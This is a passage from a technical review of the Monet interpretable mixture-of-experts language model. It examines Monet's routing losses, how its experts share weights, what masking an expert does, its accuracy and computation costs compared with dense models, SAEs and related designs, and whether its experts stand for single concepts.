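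Sharing also means that the routing can be out of date in the group's later layers. Attention layers inside the group may add information that changes what a token means, such as which sense of an ambiguous word applies. The pieces in the later layers work with the updated vector, but the choice of pieces is still based on the vector in the group's first layer.

Park and colleagues trained the larger variant with a router in every layer. It scored 51.1%, against 51.0% with shared routers, so sharing barely reduced accuracy. The test doesn't show whether separate routers would have produced cleaner experts.

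### Two extra training losses

Monet learns mainly by predicting the next token, like any language model. Park and colleagues trained on batches of 2 million tokens, so 100 billion tokens come to about 50,000 updates of the weights (arithmetic). To the prediction loss they added two others, each multiplied by a small number λ:

L = L_prediction + λ L_uniformity + λ L_ambiguity

The uniformity loss grows when the router uses some pieces much more than others. If pᵢ is the average weight of piece i over many tokens, the loss for one head and one side is

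−(1/512) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

It is lowest, at ln 512 = 6.238, when every piece has an average weight of 1/512. The amount above this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between equal use and actual use of the pieces, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The ambiguity loss is one minus the weight of the top piece, averaged over tokens, heads and sides. It is close to zero if the router puts nearly all its weight on one piece and high if it spreads the weight over many.

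A layer with four pieces and four tokens shows why the training needs both:

- If every token gives all its weight to piece 1, the ambiguity is zero but three pieces are idle.
- If every token gives a quarter of its weight to each piece, all pieces are equally busy but none specialises, and the ambiguity is 0.75.
- If each token gives all its weight to a different piece, both losses are as low as they can be.

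The uniformity formula in the paper can't be correct as printed, because it takes the logarithm of ĝ, the weight after selection, which is zero for every discarded piece, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The released code doesn't resolve the problem, because it gives discarded pieces a weight of exactly zero and computes only the prediction loss, though it reserves a place for an auxiliary loss.

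If both losses use the same routing weights, their reported values imply that the training code averages the weights over many tokens before taking the logarithm, as in the formula above. With λ = 0.001, Park and colleagues measured a uniformity loss of 6.280 and an ambiguity loss of 0.497, so the piece with the most weight held about half the weight on its side. If the code took the logarithm separately for each token, the uniformity loss would work out to at least 6.92, the value when the other 511 pieces share the remaining weight equally. That is higher than the measured 6.280. Averaging first also fits the paper's description of a loss that keeps routing "evenly distributed across tokens and batches".

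### What the losses changed

Park and colleagues trained the 1.4B model with four settings of λ. The third and fifth columns are arithmetic from their figures, and the accuracy is the average over the same eight benchmarks with five examples:

| λ | Uniformity loss | Excess over 6.238 | Ambiguity loss | Average weight of the top piece | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.433 | 0.195 | 0.611 | 39% | 50.5% |
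| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.109 | 0.584 | 42% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.042 | 0.497 | 50% | 51.0% |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.024 | 0.260 | 74% | 50.2% |

The router used its pieces fairly evenly even without the extra losses. An excess of 0.195 is equivalent to half the pieces getting 57% more than an equal share and the other half 57% less. With λ = 0.001, which Park and colleagues used for all their models, the imbalance works out to 28%.

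The ambiguity loss responded more strongly. When each side gives half its weight to one piece, the top expert in a head has a routing score of about 0.25 if the two sides vary independently. With λ = 0.005, the calculated score would be about 0.55. So in the published models, the other experts in a head typically have more combined weight on a token than the leading expert.

Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the four settings, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model is robust to the choice of λ. They chose 0.001 because it gave the highest accuracy, but that was only half a point higher than with no extra losses, and the paper doesn't indicate how much accuracy would vary between repeated training runs.

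The ablation doesn't measure interpretability, the property that matters most for Monet. Park and colleagues say that minimising the ambiguity loss leads to "more distinct and interpretable expert roles", but they compare only accuracy and the two losses. The ambiguity loss rewards a router for choosing decisively, so a router that sorted tokens by spelling or position in a sentence could do as well on this loss as one that sorted them by meaning. Setting λ = 0.005 made routing much more decisive and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so it would have been informative to test whether it also made the experts easier to interpret. Both losses also share one λ, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

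To prevent overfitting and reduce computation, Park and colleagues froze the routing keys when they tuned the 1.4B model to follow instructions and when they taught it to handle images. The pieces that make up the experts could still change, so an expert's contribution could change even though its keys stayed the same.

### Even use and uneven concepts

In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, a balancing loss keeps all experts in use and spreads the work evenly over the chips. Monet computes every piece for every token, so the loss only serves to keep all experts in use. But using experts equally conflicts with the aim of one concept per expert, because some concepts are far more common than others.

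If the router used all 512 pieces on a side equally, each would get about 0.2% of a head's weight on that side. A concept that occurs in 2% of tokens would then need about ten pieces. A concept that occurs in one token in 100,000 would use only about 1/200 of a piece's share, so that piece would have to serve many other concepts too (arithmetic). The more evenly the router uses its pieces, the less a single piece can match a single concept.

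The uniformity loss applies to pieces, however, not to pairs. If a layer has two input halves and two output halves, and each gets half the weight on its side, experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) could still get all the weight while (1, 2) and (2, 1) get none. In the full-sized layer, equal use of the pieces allows an expert to have any average weight between zero and 0.2% in a head. A rare concept can therefore have an expert to itself, but that expert's two pieces must be used mostly in other experts.

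Experts can also be kept in use without a uniformity loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each expert in a conventional mixture-of-experts model its own cut-off, a running average estimated from all tokens' scores, and sent a token to every expert whose cut-off it exceeded. They report balanced use without any auxiliary loss in models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu like Monet. Monet uses the same cut-off for all 512 pieces on one side of a head, so a piece whose scores are generally low is seldom chosen, and only the uniformity loss counters this. Giving each piece its own cut-off might make that loss unnecessary, but it wouldn't remove the conflict with concept frequency, since a piece that handled only a rare concept would still have to receive as many tokens as the others.

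## How separate is one expert from the others that share its pieces?

No weight in a Monet layer belongs to one expert alone. Each expert is made of two pieces, and each piece serves 512 experts. An expert therefore shares one piece with each of 1,022 others, its neighbours, and neither piece with the remaining 261,121. The routing keys also belong to the pieces, so an expert's neighbours tend to switch on with it. Because the weights are shared, a researcher can't edit an expert without also changing neighbours.

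### Each head selects a rectangle

In each head, the routing score of expert (i, j) is the weight of piece i times the weight of piece j. If we write a head's scores as a grid of 512 rows and 512 columns, every row is a multiple of every other row, so the grid has rank one. Any two rows i and i′ and any two columns j and j′ then satisfy

gᵢⱼ × gᵢ′ⱼ′ = gᵢⱼ′ × gᵢ′ⱼ

because both sides multiply the same four piece weights. If a head gives weight to experts (i, j) and (i′, j′), the left side is above zero. The right side must be above zero as well, so experts (i, j′) and (i′, j) also get weight.

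At least one of these extra experts has at least as much weight as the weaker intended expert, because otherwise the product on the right would be too small. When a head gives the two intended experts equal weight, each gets at most 25% of the head's total, so at least half goes to unintended experts (arithmetic).

Adding up eight heads gives a grid of rank eight at most. A token can activate eight experts in different rows and columns, and no others, if each head puts all its weight on one of them. It can't do this with nine, because they would form a grid of rank nine. The limit is six such experts in the 850M model and twelve in the 4.1B model.

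The published models concentrate their weight less sharply. On the earlier estimate for the 1.4B model, the leading expert in a head gets about 25% of the weight, experts that share one piece with it get about 50%, and experts that share neither piece get about 25% (arithmetic).

PEER has a milder form of the same coupling. It adds row and column scores instead of multiplying them, then keeps the 16 experts with the highest totals. Suppose two of those experts are in different rows and columns. The two experts that combine one's row with the other's column have scores that add up to the same sum, so at least one of them scores as high as the weaker of the original two and is also kept. PEER can drop the other. The extra expert in PEER also has its own weights, whereas Monet's extra experts reuse the halves of the intended ones.

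If each head in Monet kept only one piece per side, the rectangle would shrink to one expert and the coupling would disappear. The most decisive router that Park and colleagues trained, with λ = 0.005, came closest to this, but accuracy was slightly lower.

### Active experts per token

In the code example that expands the grid for "City and County of San Francisco", Park and colleagues also count the active experts in the 1.4B VD model. They add up each expert's scores over the eight heads of one routing group and count the experts that score above 1%. The counts are 62 for the start marker, 60 for "City", 16 for "and", 102 for "County", 11 for "of", 70 for "San" and 67 for "Francisco".

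The two function words use the fewest experts. For "of", the router uses 11 experts across eight heads, close to one per head. For "County", it uses an average of about 13 per head. A head that divided its weight evenly over three left pieces and four right pieces would activate twelve experts with 8.3% each. Eight such heads using different pieces would activate 96 experts from 56 pieces (arithmetic). The number of active experts therefore overstates how many separate choices the router has made.

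The count also depends on the cut-off. The eight heads have a total weight of 800%, so an expert at 1% holds only 1/800 of it. If each side of a head keeps 32 pieces, up to 8,192 experts, or about 3% of the layer's experts, have some weight on a token (arithmetic). Seven tokens are also too few to establish what is typical.

Even when an expert has a high routing score, other experts can hold much of the routing weight. Expert 54,136 in group 4 of a 1.4B model responds to "Bay" in words such as "Bayesian", and its highest score in the examples is 64%. If that figure is a sum over heads, the expert holds 8% of the group's routing weight on that token. If it all comes from one head, with 80% on each of the expert's two pieces, the experts that share one of those pieces get another 32% in that head.

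### One number for four networks

"Expert 54,136 of group 4" names four different networks, one in each of layers 13 to 16, which share a single routing score.

A list of the highest-scoring tokens therefore shows when the four networks are active, but not what any of them does. One network could add information about statistics while another helps complete the word, and the list would look the same. Setting the score to zero switches off all four, so this test can't show which layer caused a change in the model's answers.

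In the released code's numbering, 54,136 = 512 × 105 + 376, so the Bayesian expert joins pieces 105 and 376. Park and colleagues contrast it with Expert 48,936 in the same group, which responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and to "Water" in the names of water authorities. Expert 48,936 joins pieces 95 and 296. The two experts share no pieces, so the model handles these two uses of "Bay" with separate weights. A harder test of separation would compare the Bayesian expert with experts that share one of its pieces. These experts receive weight on many of the same tokens because of the coupling.

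### Monet as a layer with reshuffled neurons

The idea that Monet is an ordinary feedforward layer with forced sparsity and reshuffled hidden neurons makes the sharing easier to see, and we can check it against the equations. Let a = σ(Ux) be the list of all 8,192 hidden values, in 512 blocks of 16. Let V be the matrix of all the output halves side by side, and let G be the 512 × 512 grid of routing scores, summed over the heads. Leaving out the biases, the HD layer computes

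V (Gᵀ ⊗ I₁₆) a

The ordinary layer computes V a. The middle factor replaces each block of hidden values with a weighted sum of blocks, with weights from G. The symbol ⊗ I₁₆ means that it does this separately for each of the 16 positions within a block. The description is therefore right about the stored weights and the order of the steps.

But the middle step blends the blocks and causes the 128-number bottleneck described earlier, so "reshuffling" is too mild a word for it. A shuffle would only move the values, without losing any.

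An HD layer can't behave like the ordinary layer whose weights it resembles, because G would have to be the identity grid, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity grid has rank 512, while G has rank eight at most.

The sparsity is also coarser than in an SAE. The router gives one weight to a whole block of 16 neurons, so it can't keep one neuron in a block and discard another. The squared ReLU sets some individual neurons to zero, but it would do that in an ordinary layer too.

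In a VD layer, the reshuffling applies to only half of the output weights. With a¹ and a² as the hidden values of the left and right pieces, the first half of the output is

V¹¹ (S ⊗ I₈) a¹ + V¹² (G ⊗ I₈) a²

Here S is a diagonal matrix that holds each left piece's total weight across the heads. The first term scales each block without moving it, so the term is an ordinary layer with a sparse gate. Only the second term moves and adds blocks. The second half of the output has the same form.

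### Masking one expert

To mask an expert, a researcher sets one cell of the grid to zero, so the layer's fast formula no longer applies. One of Monet's authors has explained that the team instead multiplies the two lists of piece weights into the full grid, sets the chosen experts to zero and computes the layer from all the experts. The author described the extra memory and computation as a current limitation.

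The full grid holds 256 times as many numbers as the two lists combined. For a 2,000-token text, at two bytes per number, the expanded scores of one routing group take about 8.4 gigabytes, while the lists take about 33 megabytes (calculated).

The equations allow a method that takes less computation when masking only a few experts. Setting one cell to zero changes the layer's output by exactly that expert's output times its total score, so the layer could run normally and then subtract this amount. This is less attractive for thousands of experts, which is how many Park and colleagues mask in each group to remove an academic subject.

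In the toy layer from earlier, four experts sum to an output of (0.92, 0.46). Masking expert (1, 2) removes its contribution of (0, 0.84) and changes the output to (0.92, −0.38). Input half 1 still affects the result through expert (1, 3), and output half 2 still affects it through expert (3, 2), which contributes (0, 0.54). This contribution has the same direction as the masked expert's and is about two-thirds as large. If the remaining scores keep their values, the head's total weight falls from 1 to 0.58.

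Masking one expert leaves both of its pieces in the model, where 1,022 neighbouring experts still use one or the other, so masking doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone. Masking a piece is faster but removes all 512 experts that use it. Masking both pieces removes the intended expert and all its neighbours.

Strengthening an expert raises the same difficulty. If a researcher increases the weight of piece i to boost expert (i, j), every other active expert in row i gets stronger too. Adding the expert's output directly to the layer's output would avoid this, but would require one small extra calculation for each expert.

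### Sharing a set of templates

Other researchers have built many experts from few weights without coupling them in this way. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) treats the weights of N experts as one three-dimensional block of numbers, where each slice is one expert's weight matrix. The layer stores only smaller factors of this block and computes its output from them.

In CP, the simpler of the paper's two versions, the experts share R templates, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. Each expert is a weighted sum of the templates, with its own R weights. For N experts with inputs of length I and outputs of length O, this takes R × (N + I + O) parameters, compared with N × I × O for separate experts. In the other version, called tensor ring, each expert has only a 4 × 4 grid of its own, or 16 numbers, at the settings used in the experiments.

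Each expert has its own gating vector, which scores it independently of the others, so the layer can activate two experts without activating any third. It can also mask one expert by setting a single value to zero. In the experiments, the experts stayed in use without an extra loss term.

The team used the design to test whether experts become more specialised as their number grows, which Monet's published models leave open. They added a multilinear layer to image classifiers, switched off one expert at a time and recorded the relative drop in accuracy for each of 1,000 image classes. They compared each expert's profile with an ideal one, in which accuracy falls to zero for one class and stays the same for all others. The average distance from the ideal shrank steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

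This supports Monet's central hypothesis, but only for images and with far fewer experts than Monet uses. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing. For text, the researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, with 256 experts in each block. The loss on held-out text was 2.886 with tensor ring and 2.893 with CP, compared with 2.876 for the ordinary model. The evidence that these text experts specialise consists of examples, such as one expert that responds to comparison operators in code and scientific writing.

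The parameters of this design grow linearly with the number of experts, as Park and colleagues object, and most of the growth comes from the gating vectors. With 262,144 experts and a width of 2,048, the tensor-ring grids would need about 4 million numbers per layer and the gating vectors about 537 million (calculated). Monet's router is smaller, at 16.8 million parameters, because it scores pieces instead of experts, which also couples the experts that share pieces.

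### Sharing one output matrix

Some of the same researchers later proposed Mixture of Decoders, a design for replacing the feedforward layers of trained models (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*). All the experts share the hidden layer and one output matrix D. Each expert has its own list of scaling factors, one for each output number. For hidden values z, expert n computes the shared output Dᵀz and multiplies each number in it by the expert's factor for that number.

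For example, suppose the shared output is (2, 3), expert A has factors (1, 0.5) and expert B has factors (3, 2). Expert A outputs (2, 1.5) and expert B outputs (6, 6). If each has a weight of 0.5, the layer outputs (4, 3.75). It gets the same result by averaging the factors first, which gives (2, 1.25), and then multiplying the shared output by that average once. The layer can therefore use tens of thousands of experts without computing any of them separately.

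If none of an expert's scaling factors is zero, its output matrix has the same rank as the shared matrix D, so the expert isn't confined to a few output directions. By contrast, a Monet expert in the 1.4B model can write in only 16 directions. At GPT-2's width, 21,490 separate output matrices would need about 51 billion weights, while D and the scaling factors need about 19 million (my calculation).

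Oldfield and colleagues trained these layers, with up to 86,015 experts each, to imitate the original layers of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared the layers with transcoders, which are wide feedforward layers with few active neurons, trained for the same task. At every level of sparsity, swapping in a Mixture of Decoders layer damaged the model's predictions less than swapping in a transcoder. On 34 tests of whether single units predict known concepts or steer the text, the experts did about as well as the transcoders' neurons.

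One expert in each layer learned a transformation common to many tokens, which let the other active experts specialise. So these layers are better at imitating the trained layers they replace, and about equal in how well their units match concepts. But they are still approximations, which Monet avoids by training the experts from the start.

The table compares how much is private to one expert at a width of 2,048 (arithmetic):

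| Design | What the experts share | What belongs to one expert | How the layer scores experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | all weights and routing keys | nothing | as the product of two piece weights |
| PEER | the routing keys | 4,096 weights | as the sum of a row score and a column score |
| Multilinear, tensor ring | the input and output factors | 16 numbers and 2,048 gating weights | separately |
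| Mixture of Decoders | the hidden layer and the output matrix | 2,048 scaling factors and 2,048 gating weights | separately |

Separate scores make it easy to switch one expert off, but they don't make its computation independent. In Mixture of Decoders, masking an expert removes its list of scaling factors, but the other experts all still use the output matrix that those factors scale.

### Independent rank-one experts

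The remaining option is to share no weights and make each expert as small as possible, as PEER does. A rank-one expert responds to a single input direction and writes in a single output direction. Ternovtsii (2026) calls such experts "monosemantic by construction" and routes tokens to them by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The paper also reports that five routing schemes with different structures gave statistically equivalent language-modelling quality. If that holds for models like Monet, designers could choose a router for its transparency without losing quality.

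But being rank one doesn't guarantee that an expert has a single meaning. A hidden neuron in an ordinary layer also has one input direction and one output direction, and such neurons can respond to both academic citations and Korean text. Oldfield and colleagues show that the gated hidden layers common in recent models are also mixtures of rank-one experts. Any gain in clarity therefore has to come from using few experts at a time and from training.

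*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2026 project that builds on PEER and Monet. Each layer contains pools of small rank-one experts with independent weights, and up to 12 experts are active per layer for each token. The pools have specialised in areas such as program code, biomedical text and academic citations without being assigned them.

The author says this falls short of the project's aim. The specialisation is at the level of pools, and knowing which text activates an expert is different from knowing what the expert computes. The experiments so far have used models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained for less than 24 hours on one or two graphics processors. The author wants to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting that it scales.

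A reader commented on the post that experts could encode meanings in combination, even with separate weights. For example, expert 1 alone could mean "dog", expert 2 alone "cat", and both together "bird". Training that only rewards good predictions encourages this, because combinations can carry extra information without more active experts. The author agreed that 12 active experts leave room for such codes and proposed a check. If experts are monosemantic, two of them should be active together about as often as chance predicts from how often each is active. This check could raise false alarms, since concepts such as "Python" and "program code" naturally occur together.

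The same measurement would mean the opposite for Monet. A Monet expert is a combination of two pieces, so a concept can belong to expert (i, j) only if the router pairs pieces i and j on particular tokens. If it paired them no more often than chance predicts, each piece would work independently of its partner, and the layer would have 1,024 meaningful units instead of 262,144. The two auxiliary losses that Park and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases because they measure each side of the pair separately.

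## What does the design cost in accuracy and computation?

Because the experts share their pieces, a Monet model is close enough in size to an ordinary transformer for a direct comparison. Park and colleagues trained their three dense baselines with the same settings as Monet and tested all the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks:

- MMLU: exam questions from 57 subjects
- ARC and OpenBookQA: school science
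- WinoGrande: working out which of two nouns a sentence refers to
- PIQA: physical common sense
- SIQA: social situations
- HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage
- CommonsenseQA: everyday knowledge

### Accuracy compared with a dense model

In a zero-shot test the prompt contains only the question, and in a five-shot test five solved examples come first. These are the average accuracies over the eight benchmarks:

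| Dense / Monet size | Examples in the prompt | Dense | Monet HD | Monet VD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 0 | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 770M / 850M | 5 | 49.2% | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 0 | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 5 | 51.8% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 0 | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 5 | 56.7% | 53.5% | 55.0% |

Monet scores lower than the dense models in every row, by 0.6 to 1.7 points for VD and 1.7 to 3.2 points for HD. Park and colleagues describe the dense models as matched in total parameters, but by calculation Monet has 8% to 10% more.

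A single gap of 0.6 points could be chance, and the rows aren't all independent, because the zero-shot and five-shot rows test the same trained models. But the gap has the same direction in every row, and VD also trails on HellaSwag in all six, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Results on some other benchmarks are mixed. For example, the 1.4B VD model beats its dense counterpart by 2.6 points on zero-shot OpenBookQA.

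Random guessing would average about 32% on these benchmarks, which offer two to five options per question. In the zero-shot test, the dense 1.3B model scores about 17 points above that. VD loses roughly 4% of this margin and HD about 13% (our calculation).

The gap can also be measured by the size of the dense model that would score the same. The 1.4B HD model ties with the dense 770M model in the zero-shot test and is half a point behind it in the five-shot test, although it has nearly twice as many parameters. VD does better. If the accuracy of dense models rises smoothly with the logarithm of their size, then by calculation the 1.4B VD model's five-shot score matches that of a dense model with about 1.1 billion parameters, and the 4.1B VD model's matches that of one with about 2.7 billion.

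Monet's accuracy rises with size at about the same rate as that of the dense models. Park and colleagues conclude that the scaling laws of dense models still apply to Monet, but scaling laws usually describe prediction loss, and the paper reports only benchmark accuracy. The accuracy gap between Monet and the dense models also shows no sign of closing across the three sizes. In the five-shot test, VD trails by 0.7 points at the smallest size, 0.8 at the middle one and 1.7 at the largest.

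### Computation

The paper measures computation in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a model performs. One TFLOP is a trillion of them. These are the totals for running about 2 million tokens through the models once, without the extra work of training:

| Model | Parameters | TFLOPs | Compared with dense | Five-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.345 billion | 6,226 | | 51.8% |
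| Monet, one router per four layers | 1.465 billion | 6,745 | 8% more | 51.0% |
| Monet, a router in every layer | 1.767 billion | 8,018 | 29% more | 51.1% |

Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the routers. A router multiplies the token's vector by 2 × H × 512 keys, where H is the number of heads. A feedforward layer's pieces hold 2 × 512 × m vectors of the same length, where m is the number of hidden neurons per expert. One router therefore does H/m times as much computation as one feedforward layer, or half as much with 8 heads and 16 neurons.

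Feedforward layers use slightly more than half of the dense model's computation, so by calculation a router in every layer should add about 27%, and one router per four layers about 7%. The measured increases are 29% and 8%. Blending the hidden values and adding the biases probably account for the difference.

H/m is also one half in the 850M and 4.1B models, so the relative amount of computation used for routing stays about the same as Monet grows. This holds only because the larger models have wider experts. Narrower experts, with the same number of heads and the same hidden layer, would require more keys and therefore more routing computation.

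Monet computes every piece for every token, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts uses a router to compute only some of its experts. OLMoE, a conventional mixture, stores 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. After training on 100 billion tokens, it averaged 50.2% in Park and colleagues' zero-shot test, compared with 48.4% for the dense 1.3B model, which uses about the same number of parameters per token. The comparison is loose because OLMoE's developers trained it on different text.

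Skipping the unused pieces is difficult on current chips. An ordinary mixture runs its experts in parallel by stacking their matrices, which requires every expert to receive the same number of tokens. The software pads the batch of any expert that receives too few and drops tokens from any that receives too many. Experts that each handle one concept would receive very unequal numbers of tokens.

A reader of the paper has proposed using block-sparse matrix multiplication. The software would sort the tokens by the pieces they use and multiply only the blocks with a weight above zero. Because the blocks can have different sizes, it wouldn't need to pad batches or drop tokens. Nobody has reported testing this on Monet. MegaBlocks, the existing software, was designed for much larger experts, so the benefit may be smaller with small blocks.

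With the default cut-off, each head keeps about 32 of the 512 pieces on each side. If the eight heads choose independently, at least one head picks a given piece for about 40% of tokens. Skipping each piece for the other 60% would avoid at most about 30% of the 1.4B model's total computation. That would more than offset the computation the routers add, but Monet would still skip a much smaller share of its work than mixtures such as Mixtral or Qwen3. A bigger saving would require fewer active pieces per head, which might reduce accuracy.

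### Gemma with sparse autoencoders inserted

Park and colleagues argue that Monet's loss of accuracy is small compared with what SAEs cause. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, together with Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They replaced the model's own values with the SAEs' reconstructions and repeated the zero-shot benchmarks:

| Model | Average accuracy | MMLU | HellaSwag |
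|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unchanged | 57.1% | 43.2% | 70.9% |
| With SAEs on the feedforward outputs | 47.3% | 32.5% | 53.7% |
| With SAEs on the token's vector between blocks | 33.7% | 25.4% | 25.9% |

The model in the last row does barely better than guessing. Its MMLU and HellaSwag scores are both within one point of 25%, the chance level for four options, and its average is about two points above the calculated average for guessing.

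The paper doesn't specify how many layers received an SAE at once. A drop this large suggests that many did, perhaps all. Each SAE after the first would then receive values already distorted by the earlier ones, and the errors would build up. In the test of removing academic subjects, inserting SAEs with 262,000 features lowered Gemma's MMLU score by only about 3.9 points, compared with 10.7 and 17.8 points here. But the SAEs in the table have only 65,000 features, and larger SAEs usually reconstruct more accurately, so width could explain part of the difference. The published figures aren't enough to determine how many layers were involved.

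The row for the feedforward outputs is the closer comparison, since Monet also replaces only the feedforward layers. SAEs on the token's vector impose a much harder condition, because everything earlier layers added to that vector must pass through them. In the closer comparison, accuracy drops by 9.8 points with the SAEs and by 0.6 to 1.0 with Monet VD in the zero-shot test. This result favours Monet if the aim is a model that computes *through* its sparse units.

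Most researchers who use SAEs don't need that, however. They can read the features from a copy of the model's values, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, and the edit described earlier lets them change a feature without adding the reconstruction error. The unchanged Gemma scores 57.1%, six points above the 4.1B VD model, though it trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Monet. Someone who wants a capable model with readable features could therefore do better with Gemma and its SAEs than with any published Monet, though these scores don't show whether the SAE features are as good as Monet's experts.

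### What later interpretable models cost

Park and colleagues submitted the paper in December 2024, and several groups have since trained models with sparse units built in. Most of them also report a modest penalty in accuracy or computation, though they measure it in different ways.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) replaced the nonlinearity in some layers with one that keeps only the largest values. These models performed well at high sparsity with a "moderate increase" in size over dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which applies the same idea to feedforward layers, found a power law relating width, sparsity and prediction loss. On this evidence, moderately wider layers can make up for extreme sparsity.

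Wider pieces might recover Monet's lost accuracy, but widening them by half would also increase the feedforward computation by half.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, compared three kinds of model at nearly equal computation per token. In their design, each layer has 768 experts and uses 38 of them for each token. Every expert reads the whole token vector but writes only one number of the output, so no two experts can write to the same place. They trained two runs of each model on 10 billion tokens:

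| Model | Parameters | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 |

Monet predicts slightly better than the dense model, but it needs 2.6 times as many parameters and keeps only about 15% of the improvement that an ordinary mixture gives, by my arithmetic. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether interpretability appears to reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues mainly compare Monet with dense models, which is natural for a design that computes every piece. Monet would probably fall further behind an ordinary mixture that does the same amount of computation per token.

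Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, report a much larger increase in computation. Before each feedforward layer, their model must express the token's vector as a combination of a few features from a very large fixed list. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach a loss of 2.808, while a dense model of similar size reached 2.828 after 3 billion. They estimate that training their design takes 8 to 14 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability. For models in which most of the *weights* are zero, they cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times.

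The equivalent dense sizes from earlier let us put Monet on roughly the same scale. The 1.4B VD model does about 1.3 times as much computation as a dense model with the same five-shot score, and the 4.1B model about 1.5 times as much. We calculated these ratios by assuming that computation is proportional to size and that the routers add 8%. This is a rough estimate from three sizes and one set of benchmarks, whereas Mack and colleagues matched models by prediction loss. Still, the difference is large enough that the two designs clearly need different amounts of computation.

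Monet may lose little accuracy partly because its routers don't constrain the token's vector or the attention layers, and because each token can use many experts.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) goes further and claims that sparsity need not reduce performance. It builds sparse features into CLIP, a model that matches images with text, during training and reports no loss. But CLIP isn't trained to predict text, so the result may not carry over to language models.

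Methods for already trained models, such as Mixture of Decoders, have also improved, so the 9.8-point loss in the Gemma test is not a good estimate of the loss from replacement today.

### Models above 4.1 billion parameters

The largest published Monet appears to have 4.1 billion parameters. As of May 2026, Park and colleagues' repository had nothing larger, and the follow-up project in *Interpretable by Construction* has used models with fewer than a billion.

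The amount of training text limits accuracy as much as the number of parameters does. OLMoE's zero-shot average rose from 50.2% after 100 billion tokens to 57.1% after 5 trillion, so a model at Monet's stage of training can still improve a lot. With longer training, Monet's gap to the dense baseline might shrink if the routers need more text to sort tokens well, or grow if the shared pieces run out of capacity sooner. Finding out would require training a Monet and a dense model side by side on far more than 100 billion tokens.

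## Does each expert stand for a single concept?

Monet gives up a little accuracy for experts that people are supposed to be able to interpret. To show that the experts are interpretable, Park and colleagues rely mainly on examples. They run a model over a large collection of text (web pages from C4 for most models, program code for CodeMonet) and list the tokens that give a chosen expert its highest routing scores, with a few words of context. The reader can then judge whether the tokens share a concept.

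### The clearest lists

Expert 73,329, in group 2 of the 1.4B model, has the most convincing list. Its ten tokens all come from the names of U.S. states, with scores from 76% to 81%. They include "ota" in "South Dakota", "owa" in "R-Iowa", "Va" in datelines such as "FORT LEE, Va.", "York" in "New York" and the letter "O" in "COLORADO". The tokens share almost no spelling, so the expert must be responding to what the words mean.

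The list for Expert 54,136, the Bayesian expert, is good evidence that routing depends on context, even though all ten tokens are "Bay" or "bay". A language model processes text from left to right, so at the token "Bay" the router cannot use the "esian" that follows. To separate "Bayesian" from "Bay Area", it has to rely on earlier words, such as "statistical inference along".

The table below summarises these two lists and six others. The number of different tokens ignores capital letters.

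| Expert | Label in the paper | Tokens listed | Different tokens | What the tokens are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,329 | U.S. States | 10 | 8 | parts of state names |
| 54,136 | Bayesian | 10 | 1 | "Bay" in "Bayes" and "Bayesian" |
| 48,936 | Bay Areas | 10 | 2 | "Water" (7) and "Bay" (3) |
| 81,396 | Electromagnetism | 9 | 3 | the ends of "Maxwell", "Maxwell's" and "Einstein" |
| 232,717 | Cartilage | 8 | 1 | the end of "cartilage" |
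| 168,250 | Biology | 19 | 9 | word fragments, and text about endangered species |
| 101,512 | Economics | 19 | 3 | "Ob" in "Obama" (13), "Ins" (5) and "best" (1) |
| 196,851 | Math | 19 | 2 | "Statistics" (18) and "Survey" (1), mostly in names of agencies |

### Labels that don't fit

Park and colleagues give the label "Bay Areas" to Expert 48,936, the other "Bay" expert. Only three of its ten tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water" in the names of water authorities in San Diego, El Paso, South Florida and Portland, none of which is in the San Francisco Bay Area. A label such as "names of American regions and their public bodies" would fit all ten, so the expert may still stand for a single concept, but not the one in its label.

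The "Chemical Compounds" expert, 147,040, is similarly ambiguous. Most of its tokens come from formulas such as HClO and CCl4, but two come from "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which seem to be recipes, and another is the "T" of the thyroid hormones T3 and T4. The expert could be responding to chemistry or to any short code of letters and digits, and ten examples aren't enough to tell which.

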